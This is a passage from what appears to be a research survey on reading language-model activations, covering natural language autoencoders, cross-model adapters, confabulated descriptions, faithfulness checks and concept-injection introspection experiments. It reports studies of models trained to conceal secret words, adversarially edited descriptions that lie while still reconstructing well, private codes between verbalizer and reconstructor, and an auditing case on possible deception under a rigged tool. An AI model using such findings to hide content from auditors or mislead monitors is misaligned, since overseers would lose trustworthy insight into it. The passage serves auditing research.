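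When Qwen3-4B read Llama-3.1-8B's activations, its answers had an average semantic similarity of 0.369 to the reference answers, compared with 0.379 when Llama read its own. The researchers call these results largely comparable. Qwen3-14B scored 0.388 on Llama's activations, so using a larger reader made up for the vectors coming from a different model. When the researchers reused a Qwen3-4B trained on Qwen3-4B's activations and trained only a new adapter for Llama's, the score was 0.346.

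The adapters are far more powerful than an affine map chosen to match activations. The default one has about 241 million trained parameters, which may be why Qwen did so much better here than with the linear projection. With that many parameters, the adapter may also do part of the reading itself. A small reader can still save computation. For a 12-billion-parameter source model, one pass through both stages of training took 14.3 GPU-hours with a four-billion-parameter reader and 33.6 with the source model as its own reader.

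A separate map for every pair of models quickly becomes impractical, since five models require $5 \times 4 = 20$ maps to cover both directions. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connect each model to a shared space of 3,072 dimensions. They first correct each model's offset and scale:

$$N_m(h) = W_m\left(\frac{h - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}\right)$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate in model $m$, and $W_m$ reduces the correlations between coordinates. An encoder $E_m$ includes this step and maps the result into the shared space. A decoder $D_n$ maps from there into model $n$, so the translation is

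$$\tilde{h}_{n \leftarrow m} = D_n(E_m(h_m))$$

A new model needs only its own encoder and decoder. For OLMo-2-7B, 10,000 matched text positions were enough to match its activations to other models' activations for the same texts more than 99% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then sent activations from five models to an unchanged natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier predicted which of nine kinds of text each description came from. It was right for 95.3% of descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations and 84.9–94.4% of those of the other models' activations, compared with 11.1% by chance. Descriptions of the other models' activations preserved the broad subject better than the details. In one example, the description for Qwen2.5-7B mentioned cancer and prevention trials, the one for SmolLM2 mentioned prostate-cancer imaging, and the one for OLMo mentioned a debate about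 cancer and diet.

These results apply only to models that passed a compatibility test. Kim and colleagues fitted a simple map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often they could use it to find the matching text among 4,096 options. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and the researchers kept only the high scorers. The low scorers may need a more flexible map, or may organise information too differently for this approach to work.

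Translating a vector also doesn't preserve how the source model would use it. When Kim and colleagues inserted a translated activation halfway up another model, the next token matched the receiving model's own prediction for the same text 72–88% of the time. That was 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points higher than the two models' usual agreement. In one test, the text was a question about which AI model the speaker was. Given a translated activation from Llama, Qwen's upper layers produced "I am Qwen". An auditor studying how Llama represents itself could easily mistake such an answer for Llama's.

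### Reading a fine-tuned relative

A lightly fine-tuned model mostly keeps the axes of its original, so a reader for the original may work on it without a map. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this on four models, each with 20 versions fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The table compares the fraction of variance explained (FVE) for these versions and for the original. The shift is the squared distance that fine-tuning moves an activation, scaled so that 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model.

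| Original model | Median shift, prompts about the secret | FVE change, prompts about the secret | FVE change, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The autoencoders transferred well except on Llama, where activations moved furthest on prompts about the secret. The size of the shift doesn't fully explain the poor transfer, because Gemma-3-27B also had a large shift but lost little FVE. The original autoencoder was no longer usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on over 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. Measuring the shift before reusing a reader is an easy precaution.

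A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description mentions what fine-tuning added. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged verbalizers to 12 models that concealed the words "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions, so an auditor who looked at only one position would usually miss it.

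### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Subtracting the original model's activation should make the change easier to see:

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_p^{\text{original}}(x)$$

Both activations come from token position $p$ in text $x$. The subtraction removes most of what the text contributes, but also the component that all the model's activations share, so the verbalizer receives an unfamiliar kind of vector.

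*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* first uses word analogies to check whether verbalizers can handle such arithmetic. For "king" minus "man" plus "woman", the description should mention "queen". When the activations came from the words themselves, the verbalizers named the right word in 80–87% of descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. The rate was still 77–82% for analogies where the verbalizers never named the answer when given only the activation of the third word ("woman" in this example).

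The researchers then described the differences between the secret-word models and their originals on neutral prompts that never mentioned the secret. For most of the fine-tuned models, at least one token position revealed the secret. The most informative positions came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers of the chat format. Activations there can't depend on what the user writes later, so an auditor needs neither a clever prompt nor a reply from the model. However, the verbalizers mentioned "book" for all the fine-tuned models and "song" for many, so a word in a description is evidence of a secret only if it appears more often for that model than for others.

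Further training helped on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers rewarded the verbalizer for naming the secrets of six models, then tested it on seven models with other secrets. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2%. On Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

Broader changes were harder to identify. An AI agent used the descriptions to try to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which were trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. It averaged 2.67 out of 5 with the autoencoder, 3.18 with an Activation Oracle and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens. An agent that could only talk to the models averaged 1.80. The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article,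 and mentioned the subject only briefly. The agent often mistook the format for the main change.

### Vectors from outside language models

A receiving model can also learn to read vectors from other kinds of models. Ghandeharioun and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who used a linear map to pass an image model's vectors to a language model, which then wrote captions.

*Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow et al., 2024) trained an adapter that lets a language model discuss embeddings of films and users. Recommendation systems use such embeddings to predict which films a person will like. The language model can describe a user's tastes from the user's vector, or describe a film that doesn't exist from a new point in the embedding space.

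The method for matching two language models can't be applied directly to a user's vector, because there is no text that both systems read to produce a pair of activations. The adapter has to learn from tasks with known answers instead. Plausibility is also not enough evidence that its output is correct, since a language model can write a convincing profile of a film fan from a few common stereotypes.

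## Checking that the description came from the vector

Suppose a model has read "My name is Maria Silva", and a reader describes the activation at the last token as "Maria Silva, a Brazilian who loves football, introduces herself to a new pen friend". The name may come from the vector, but it was also in the prompt, so reading it back reveals nothing new. Brazil and football could be the reader's guess about people called Maria Silva. The pen friend may appear only because introductions are common in letters and the reader had to finish its sentence. Even if the description is specific enough to pick this activation out of a thousand others, it might not show what the model does with the name.

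Researchers need different evidence to rule out each of these problems, and a reader can pass one test while failing another.

### Recovering the prompt

The attribute questions that many researchers use, such as which currency a country has, can be answered without the target's activations. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 64% from the source text alone, and a LatentQA reader trained from the same model did no better with access to the activations. On Ministral-8B, LatentQA averaged 61%, compared with 68% from the text alone.

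A reader could reach such scores by recovering the source text from the activations and answering from that. To test whether this is possible, the researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to turn layer-15 activations back into text. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the recovered text alone. It averaged 64%, compared with 61% for LatentQA reading the same layer directly.

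The recovered text was much less accurate with only one activation per text. The same procedure, using a small T5 model to recover the text, still averaged about 30%, compared with 10% for Patchscopes reading the same layer with one attempt. This comparison gives text recovery an advantage, because Patchscopes had no training.

These results show that recovering the input text is enough to explain LatentQA's scores on these tasks, but they don't prove that LatentQA works this way. The tasks can show whether an activation still contains the input, but anyone who saved the activation already has the input.

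### Facts that exist only in the weights

A harder test is to ask about something the target has learned but its prompt doesn't mention. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA to do this. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite drink, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. They then gave the target a prompt containing only a name, and a reader that had never seen the biographies answered questions about the person. The earlier comparison of favourite sports and board games comes from one version of PersonaQA.

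The biographies came in three versions. In the first, the attributes fit what one might guess from the name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, the names and attributes were made up. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes with a Llama model as the target.

| Biographies | Text alone | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
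| Attributes fit the name | 15.2% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1.2% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| Attributes made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LatentQA's lead in the first row disappears after the shuffle, so it isn't evidence of successful reading. Most of what remains for Patchscopes comes from sports and board games, where it could guess once per layer. The readers' answers about the shuffled model also matched the original attributes better than the ones the model had learned, so the readers were mostly giving stereotypical answers.

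To score above zero in the last row, a reader has to spell out an invented word it has never seen. The vector must carry much more information for that than for a choice between pizza and sushi, so the zeros are less serious than they appear.

In the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained the reader on made-up biographies and had it read an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. LatentQA averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. When the target Llama had also learned the biographies, the scores were 24% and 35%, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

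Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a reader that had learned the list could guess correctly about 10% of the time, even when the target lacked the relevant information. The score of zero that the researchers expect from a faithful reader is therefore too strict a standard. Patchscopes also had many guesses, while LatentQA had only one, so LatentQA's 27% is better evidence that the reader's answers came from its own knowledge.

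### Did Activation Oracles do better?

Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the shuffled test because the original data was not public. They wrote 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 invented people and fine-tuned several models on them. They then gave each fine-tuned model the prompt "My name is" followed by a name, and an oracle trained only on the original model answered open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

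On the three open models, the full oracle was about 14% accurate, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%, but oracles trained on narrower mixtures did about as well.

The prompt contained only the name, the oracle had never seen the biographies, and the shuffle had broken the link between names and attributes. The oracle therefore couldn't have found the correct answers by recovering text from the prompt or relying on stereotypes, but it could have guessed them. Training teaches an oracle to give short, plausible answers, and a common answer such as "pizza" will be right for some people. Giving the same oracle the original model's activations for the same names would measure how much of the 14% is guessing.

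The highest achievable score is also unclear. Each answer applied to only three to five people, too few to train a probe. Li and colleagues could train one on the made-up biographies, and it averaged 25%. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions correctly but fell to near chance when Karvonen and colleagues reworded the questions as yes/no. If the models can retrieve these facts only when asked in a certain way, the activation at a name may not contain them in a form any reader could use.

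### Descriptions that reconstruct well but are mostly false

Natural language autoencoders aren't answering a specific question, so they have more room to add details that the vector doesn't contain. A confabulation is a fluent claim that the source text or activation doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many confabulations in the descriptions for Claude models, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. The false claims were usually close to the text's subject. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned.

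Lek and colleagues tested descriptions from open models by having a judge split each one into single claims and compare them with the source text. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. For example, one source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave his real name first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell.

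The same descriptions were nevertheless informative. A judge who saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. To check that this wasn't just a matter of topic, Lek and colleagues compared pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured

$$\log \frac{p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{own description})}{p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{description of the other text})}$$

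This score is zero if the description mentions only that somebody lent a book. The score rose from 0.6–1.1 at the start of reinforcement learning to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps. At 1.2, the right answer is typically about 3.3 times as likely with the matching description, and at 2.4 it is about 11 times as likely.

Over the same training runs, false claims and badly written passages became more common. The correlation between reconstruction quality and a combined index of the two was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. Both quantities change during training, so the correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation. Lek and colleagues leave that question open.

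Denamganaï cites an experiment that began with deliberately false summaries, and its results support the same conclusion. With normal summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% before reinforcement learning to 7.6% after it, while with false summaries it rose from 0.08% to 0.7%. The two autoencoders ended with almost the same reconstruction quality, although the one that began with normal summaries made about ten times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning therefore did very little to correct a verbalizer that had learned to write falsehoods.

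All these rates compare claims with the text, not the activation, so they may overstate how often descriptions are wrong about the activation. For example, if a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", a description that mentions a rabbit is unsupported by the text so far but true of the model. However, a judge can't check claims about what the model is planning or believes, and the verbalizer may be no more accurate about these than about other claims.

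### Identifying a vector without describing it

A mostly false description can still lead to a good reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this is because the reconstructor only has to identify which activation the description refers to. Suppose a description lists apologetic words to which a state responds, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half may already be enough for the reconstructor to locate the vector, in which case deleting the second half would not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would matter only as far as the new words shifted the reconstruction. The reward depends on the distance between the original and reconstructed vectors, so a description with a false clause can score as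 well as one with a true clause.

Changing the model's internal state, by contrast, can test a prediction about what that state does, which a reconstruction score does not. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 activates a feature for Texas before it answers "Austin". Replacing that feature with one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento" only if the feature represents the U.S. state in question. When researchers made the replacement, the model answered "Sacramento".

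An early result by Slava Chalnev fits this argument. Denamganaï reports that Chalnev's descriptions could be used to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations more accurately than the descriptions did. Choosing one of 1,000 takes only $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of information, which a few words about the topic can supply. Chalnev concluded that the score mostly confirmed that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

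Denamganaï tested how changing one claim in a description affects the activation reconstructed from it. For example, one description made nine claims about a conversation, and changing "trademark compliance" to "copyright compliance" made one of them false. On average, such edits increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to changes in wording than to whether a claim was true. Substituting a description of another conversation increased the angle by about 24 degrees.

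This explains why the reconstructor preferred the original to its edited version only 60.2% of the time. There is another possible reason, however. Denamganaï had to assume that the original claims were true, and for the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder Lek and colleagues found that over 90% of claims lacked support. Suppose one claim in five is true, and that the reconstructor always prefers a true claim to a false one but picks at random between two false ones. Its score would be

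$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

So the result could partly reflect errors present before the edit. Using only claims that a judge had first confirmed would separate the two explanations.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, avoids this difficulty by asking only whether a claim matters to the reconstruction. For each specific claim $c$ in a description $z$, Dingeto flips it to a false alternative and measures the drop in score:

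$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no closer than a mismatched pair. The Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder scored 0.84 overall, but only about 2% of 1,517 claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when flipped. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true share is about 7.5%. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the description.

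False wording can also carry information. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, false words that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. When the descriptions were tested on a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that mattered to reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Denamganaï found little sign of such codes in full-sized autoencoders, where paraphrasing does limited damage. Swapping the reconstructor is still a useful check, because a paraphrase may preserve the false word that carries the code.

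### Which claims deserve more trust?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for recurring themes, and two findings support this. The source text supported broad themes more often than names, quotations and other details. When they ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred across tokens were true more often than claims that didn't. But a verbalizer also repeats some claims regardless of the activation, so repetition is informative only for claims that appear less often for unrelated activations.

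The reconstructor can help somewhat in telling true claims from false ones. In the same study, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too noisy to judge a single claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that deleting related false claims also hurt more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both results would be expected if claims closer to the subject help reconstruction more and true claims are closest on average. None of the deleted claims concerned the model's own processing.

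The same paper suggests going further with a causal test, in which researchers rewrite the clause and reconstruct the vector from both versions of the description. If the reconstructed vector doesn't change, its score is no evidence for the clause. If it does change, they can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. That result would show that the state affects behaviour, but it wouldn't settle whether "belief" or "plan" is the right word for it.

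Better training can reduce the number of false claims in the first place. Flow-NLA, which has the reconstructor remove noise from an activation instead of predicting it outright, had the lowest rate on every model that Lek and colleagues tested:

| Target model | Released autoencoder | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
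| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Its descriptions were about as useful as the others for classifying the source text. But most of their claims were still unsupported, and the new reward still doesn't compare any claim with the text.

### Making the target model easier to check

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the reader. In this method, called RECAP, researchers choose some content in advance and add small linear predictors that must recover it from the model's activations. The model and the predictors train together on

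$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

where $w$ sets how much the extra task counts. A new probe, trained afterwards, can then check whether a description is right about that content.

On the template texts, this made the chosen content fully readable by new probes. Verbalizers trained afterwards stated it correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. New probes detected the chosen words with an AUC of at least 0.95, up from 0.77–0.80, but a new verbalizer stated the content correctly 44–46% of the time. In the control, it almost never did.

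The RECAP probe, which reads the activation directly, is a better defence against deliberate lies than the verbalizer. Dingeto had an adversary edit descriptions to include false claims while still reconstructing the activation well, and the edits removed about 87% of the reconstruction penalty for lying. The RECAP probe still separated lies from true claims with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to chance.

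The method works only for someone who controls the model's training, and only for content they thought to list, so it can't reveal an objective they didn't suspect. The list also needs care, because with 512 words to detect, the predictors initially minimised their loss by always predicting "absent". Only a separately trained probe showed that they had made nothing readable.

### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

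A claim in a description deserves more confidence as it passes each of these checks.

1. **Inject an empty or shuffled vector.** Keep the prompt, layer and scale the same, but inject an activation from an unrelated text. Whatever still appears comes from the prompt or the reader. A zero vector works for an adapter, where it exposes the bias. It doesn't work with norm-matched addition, which divides by the vector's length.
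2. **Compare with the input text.** Give a model the source text up to the same token, ask the same question and allow the same number of attempts. If it does as well, the description may be right, but the vector has added nothing that the text didn't already offer.
3. **Try a case with a known answer.** Read an activation from a model or prompt where the state in question is certainly present, and another where it is certainly absent. The reader should tell them apart with the settings chosen beforehand. A fact fine-tuned into the weights, as in PersonaQA, is one way to create such a pair.
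4. **Sample repeatedly.** Generate many descriptions at the same token and at its neighbours, and count how often the claim appears. Compare that with its rate for the shuffled vectors, since a reader's favourite mistakes also repeat.
5. **Test the claim causally.** Change the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the claim predicts.

### Applying the checks to a rigged calculation

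When the rigged code tool returned 492, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. Two claims in the autoencoder's descriptions need checking: that the model relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand, and that deception was involved.

For the first check, the most useful replacement activation comes from the same conversation with the tool unrigged, so that it returns 491. If the descriptions still mention deception, the rigged result didn't cause those mentions. Activations from unrelated conversations would show how often the verbalizer mentions deception anyway.

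The text baseline is hard to beat in this case. A model that sees only the transcript can do the sum, notice that 492 is wrong and guess that the assistant relied on its own arithmetic. The theme of deception could also come from the text. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the system prompt presented the tool's outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, while telling the model to report results accurately. A reader that picked up only this instruction might well write about concealment.

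The verbalizer could be tested on two sums where we know whether the model can have the answer before calling the tool: one it can do instantly, and one far too long to work out by then. Descriptions of the second should not mention an answer worked out in advance. If they do, the verbalizer is producing a plausible account of tool use instead of describing what is in the activation.

The references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. They could reflect something that really happened at that token, or they could be a one-off confabulation. Sampling twenty descriptions there would help distinguish the two.

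The researchers used attribution graphs for the causal check. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they contributed more to the final answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output. This is good evidence that the model used an answer it had already computed, though the graphs only estimate effects from gradients. A more direct test would replace the activations that hold 491 with those from a sum with a different answer and see whether the model reports the new number. The graphs don't show whether the model represented its report as deceptive, so the claim about deception remains a hypothesis.

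## Writing a concept or a saved state into a running model

The causal check requires writing to the model. The simplest thing to write is a concept, and the usual procedure has five steps:

1. Compute a concept vector by subtraction, for a word such as "bread".
2. Choose a target layer, usually the one that supplied the vector.
3. Choose the token positions that will receive the vector.
4. Choose a strength, the scale that multiplies the vector, usually by trying several.
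5. Let the model generate text, then repeat the run without an injection and again with a random direction of the same length.

The positions where a vector is injected determine how the concept can reach the reply. *Latent Introspection* (2026) first checked that its "cat" vector made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B talk about cats. In the actual experiments, it never injected the vector while the model was generating words, so the vector could affect the reply only through attention to the altered positions. An injection that continues during the reply also pushes every new word towards the concept.

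Depending on the experiment, a strength of 4 can mean the raw concept vector multiplied by 4, the concept vector rescaled to length 4, or the concept vector rescaled to four times the typical length of an activation at that layer.

Injecting a random vector of the same length shows whether any vector of that size would have had the same effect. This control is imperfect because, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out, vectors of the same length can disrupt the model by different amounts. A concept vector might disrupt the model more than a random one because later layers respond to it more strongly.

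### Why weak injections do nothing and strong ones garble the text

Each layer normalises its input, so what matters is how far the injection turns the activation. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation $h$ and $s$ times as long, the cosine similarity between the result and $h$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}$$

At $s = 0.1$ this is 0.995, a turn of about 6 degrees, which the additions of later layers can easily outweigh. At $s = 1$ it is 0.71, so the next layer receives equal amounts of the concept and the original content. At $s = 4$ it is 0.24, and little of the original content is left.

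In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1's replies changed with the strength of the injection. When the injection is weak, the model usually answers as if nothing had happened. When it is somewhat stronger, the concept can appear in the wording, as when the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When it is very strong, the model no longer addresses the question. After an injection of "vegetables", it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and at still higher strengths the text was often garbled.

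The usable range of strengths also depends on where the vector is injected. A vector four times the length of an activation can be harmless if it is injected only into one sentence of a long prompt, because the question stays intact. Injecting the same vector at every position would disrupt the question too, leaving the model with almost nothing to answer.

### Asking the model whether it notices

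Lindsey told Claude models that researchers can inject thoughts into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the reply. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. The order mattered because a model that named the concept first could infer the injection from its own words. This happened with injections at later layers, where one reply denied any injected thought, mentioned "amphitheaters", and then remarked that this was odd.

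Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did similarly well, and the other Claude models mostly did worse. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, but some variants trained to avoid refusals often did. Models not trained as assistants had so many false positives that they never did better than chance.

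In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B.

| Model | Target layer | Strength | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About two-thirds up | 2 | Not reported | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
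| Gemma3-27B | 37 of 62 | 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 37 of 62 | 4 | About 37% | Not reported | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 | 3.5–6 | 53.9% | At most 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30 | 7–10 | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The rows are not directly comparable because Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of their rates, while Lindsey counted them as failures. At some of Lederman and Mahowald's settings, most replies were incoherent. The zeros also come from few trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce no false alarms in 50 trials about 8% of the time.

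At strength 4, Gemma's detection rate varied widely between concepts. The model reported 66.1% of injections for the 242 concepts it detected most readily, and 8.8% for the other 258. Random directions were harder for Opus 4.1 to detect than concepts. The model reported none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it reported only 9 in 100.

An injection can also change a model's account of its earlier output. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Its answers usually called the word an accident, but did so less often when Lindsey had also injected the "bread" vector at the tokens before the word. Injecting an unrelated concept there had less effect, and injecting "bread" only after the word had none. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the model,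 well before the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

### Is the model just more likely to say yes?

*Detecting the Disturbance*, from December 2025, found that injections into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the probability of "yes" whatever the question. The researchers compared the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" with and without an injection, and counted any shift towards "YES" as a detection. By this measure, the model was 97.3% accurate when they injected after the first layer at strength 5.

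They then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The score shifted towards "YES" by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The model's initial preference for "NO" was 3.96, so on average it would still have answered "NO" after the strongest of these shifts.

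Larger models don't fit this explanation as well. Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which Qwen and Llama 405B denied an injection. Injections often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the last layers suppressed this increase. On simple questions whose answer was obviously "no", injections lowered the ratio.

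However, some of their other controls produced false claims. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald still find an effect beyond these biases, but only at certain layers and strengths.

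*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests a more specific version of the objection, in which concepts trigger a "yes" only because their vectors happen to point along one affirmative direction $d$. For any two concept vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$d \cdot (a - b) = -\,d \cdot (b - a)$$

so if a single direction were responsible, injecting $a - b$ and injecting $b - a$ could not both trigger a report. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both did so 23.3% of the time. Exchanging only the component along the direction that best distinguished detected from undetected concepts also didn't fully reverse the results. For the easily detected ones, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%, and exchanging everything except that component lowered it to 44.4%. The direction therefore explains part of the effect.

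The researchers traced the rest to two groups of features. One group, in the later layers, promotes "No" by default. The other responds to many kinds of injected vectors soon after the injection and suppresses the first group. This arrangement comes from training the model as an assistant. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms disappeared only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

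Models may be able to report much more than they do, because they answer "No" by default. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma that produces refusals, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single constant vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained much smaller models to detect injections reliably.

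### Finding the altered sentence

A general tendency to say "yes" can't help a model pick out which of ten sentences was altered. The same Llama model that failed the control in *Detecting the Disturbance* identified the altered sentence up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). It also recognised which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). Both results required injection in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance for injections after about layer 10. The researchers suggest that the model needs many layers to carry the signal to the answer, and that the residual stream meanwhile recovers from the disturbance.

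In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by altering a single token and adding the option "none". Three open models located 44–66% of the injections, averaged over six label styles, and correctly chose "none" in 63–89% of trials without an injection. The weakest result came from Llama with shuffled digits as labels, when it wrongly named a position in 87% of trials without an injection.

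The study also identified the attention heads involved, which are units within a layer that move information between tokens. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer influence which position it reports. The researchers combined the middle-layer heads' outputs from a run with one altered token and the later heads' outputs from a run with a different altered token. The model usually reported the position altered in the later heads' run. Restoring the middle-layer heads to their undisturbed state suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried the location.

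With random directions of the same length, accuracy was below chance. Zou and colleagues had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials but did not select random directions in the same way, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the models respond to a vector's meaning rather than its length.

### What a probe finds before the model can report it

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026) examines how hard it is to find the altered sentence. The researchers injected a vector into one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B, which has public checkpoints from many stages of training, processed them. They added the vector after the first layer, at four times the length of a typical activation there. For each checkpoint, they compared the model's answer with that of a linear probe that read the layer 24 activation at the prompt's last token.

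| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A simple probe could identify the location with almost perfect accuracy long before the model could report it. Some of this information was available before any training, because attention with random weights still carries a trace of a large disturbance to later tokens. In networks with random weights and no question in the prompt, a probe could identify the sentence 21.5% of the time even after 256 further tokens, compared with 11.1% by chance. During training, the model learns to turn this existing trace into an answer.

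A model that fails to report an injection may still contain the information. The released model's accuracy was only 37.7% when the injection came at layer 6, so a poor result at one setting is weak evidence that a model can't report injections. A correct answer shows that the model can access a signal that is easy to find, but it is little evidence that the model could explain its reasoning or motives.

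The results also complicate the finding about random directions. Half of the injections in the OLMo experiment were random, so with an overall accuracy of 89.6%, the model must have located at least 79% of the random directions, even if it located every concept. The injected vectors were long and covered a whole sentence, and the model had no "none" option, so a model can apparently locate a meaningless disturbance if it is large enough.

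### An unusual state or an injected thought

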